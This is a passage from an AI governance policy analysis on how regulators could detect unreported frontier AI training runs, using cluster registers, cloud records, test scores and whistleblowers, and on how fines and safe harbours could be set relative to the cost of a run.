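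A register of large computing clusters would also cover developers who own their chips. Officials could build one from company announcements, compulsory reports by cluster owners and sales records from chipmakers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, with far weaker powers than a government has. Officials who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of individual sites, which includes only large and visible ones, covers 15 percent of the chips.

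Satellite images can fill some of the gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that such images reliably show data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, a site of that size would need about 290 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but only 29 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. A register based on satellite images would therefore be much more useful for the American threshold than for the EU's.

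Officials can also test released models and check whether any performs too well for its reported compute. Scaling laws let them roughly estimate compute from test scores. This is weak evidence because a developer may have found a better method. DeepSeek's R1 matched a leading model with less than half the compute set as the EU threshold, so a regulator that treated its scores as proof of a violation would probably have been wrong. The comparison is still useful for deciding which developers to question.

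Employees may be the best source of information about unreported runs, especially when the developer uses the model only internally. A large run involves engineers, data centre staff and managers who approve the budget, and many of them will know whether the company filed. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which could leave out an engineer who only keeps the chips running. A reporting law should protect anyone who learns of a run through work, including contractors and cloud company staff.

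Each method requires a different legal power and reveals different information.

| Method | Legal power it needs | What it can miss | Cost in confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing compute estimates | Access to training records, which the Commission can demand under Article 91 of the AI Act | Records that are false but consistent | Officials see details of the model's design |
| Cloud records | A duty on cloud companies to keep usage records and hand them over | Data centres that developers own | Officials see when and how heavily a customer used the chips |
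| Customer identification | A duty on cloud companies, and agreements with other countries | Customers of providers abroad, and developers with their own chips | Officials learn who owns and controls large customers |
| Register of clusters | Reporting duties for cluster owners and chip sellers | Small sites, and what the owner uses the chips for | A leaked list would help spies and saboteurs |
| Test scores | Power to question the developer | Models that outsiders can't test | Almost none for a released model |
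| Whistleblowers | Protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over secrecy agreements | Runs that no insider reports | The regulator may receive trade secrets |

Because so few companies can afford a frontier run, a regulator could start with a register of large clusters and a protected channel for employees to report violations. It could then ask the owner of each large cluster to confirm in writing every quarter that it had reported all runs above the threshold. This would cost little, and a false statement would be much easier to punish than a failure to report.

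### Fines compared with the cost of a run

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million. The last column below shows what each maximum penalty would total if one missed notice went uncorrected for a year. The figures for the two state laws and the FRONTIER Act are hypothetical, because none of them requires notice of a training run. Their fines are for breaches of other duties, such as reporting safety incidents.

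| Rule | Maximum fine | One violation lasting a year |
|---|---|---|
| HSR Act | $53,088 a day | $19.4 million |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million |
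| FRONTIER Act (July text) | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million |

The summary from Rep. Trahan's office also lists a fine of up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order, and criminal penalties for wilful violations.

A fine of $1 million is less than 1.5 percent of the cost of the run. Whether that is too low depends on what the developer gains by not filing. If the law requires only a notice, the developer saves about $63,000 in paperwork, and a $1 million fine would outweigh that saving even if the chance of getting caught were only 7 percent. But if the notice also starts a thirty-day wait that would cost the developer $50 million in sales, and the developer thinks it has an even chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to outweigh the gain. A fine would reach that amount after 100 days at the FRONTIER Act's daily rate, and after more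 than five years at the HSR rate.

A developer has even more to gain from not filing if it expects officials to restrict its model, so a legislature that adds stronger powers to a notice rule also has to raise the fines.

Fines based on turnover don't work well for new companies. A developer could raise $3 billion from investors, earn nothing and face a maximum fine of €15 million under the AI Act. A better maximum would be the larger of 3 percent of turnover and the cost of the unreported run. Erben and colleagues warn that training costs are hard to measure, because it is unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments. A law could avoid that dispute by defining the cost as chip-hours multiplied by a published rental price.

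Larger fines could also help officials find violations by increasing the rewards for whistleblowers. Under American securities law, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects when penalties exceed $1 million. At those rates, a $1 million fine would yield a reward of at most $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career.

The Edwards settlement also requires Edwards to notify the FTC before it buys any stake in a company that sells or is testing the same kind of heart valve in the United States. An AI law could similarly require a developer that hid a run to report every run above a tenth of the usual threshold for the next three years. This would be more useful to officials than a fine that a law firm or insurer might pay.

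### Honest mistakes and precautionary filing

A developer can cross the threshold by accident. Its compute estimate can be too low even when it falls within the European Commission's 30 percent margin, or it might extend the run by two weeks because the model is still improving.

A safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from penalties if they meet set conditions, would help in such cases. The law could let a developer file a precautionary notice without conceding that the run will cross the threshold. The developer would owe no fee and have no further duties unless the run did cross it. A developer that filed no precautionary notice would still be protected if it had a written estimate below the threshold, kept count during training and filed within two weeks of learning that the total would cross the threshold. Without the requirement for a written estimate, a developer could protect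 itself by not counting.

Officials would receive some notices about runs that turned out to be too small to require one. This would be a minor burden, because few AI runs come close to the threshold. Unnecessary merger filings would be more of a nuisance, since each filing starts a review and costs the buyer at least $35,000.

Developers that discover a missed notice much later need a different kind of protection. A daily fine encourages a company to file soon after the deadline, but it also makes coming forward more expensive each day. At $1 million a day, a developer that found its mistake after 200 days would face a fine of $200 million and might keep quiet. The FTC's leniency doesn't fully solve this problem, because even when the agency closes a case without a penalty, it keeps the right to seek one later.

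A law could instead cap the fine at ten days' worth for a developer that came forward before officials contacted it and gained nothing from the delay. The cap should not apply to a developer that filed a false notice or benefited from the cap in the past five years.
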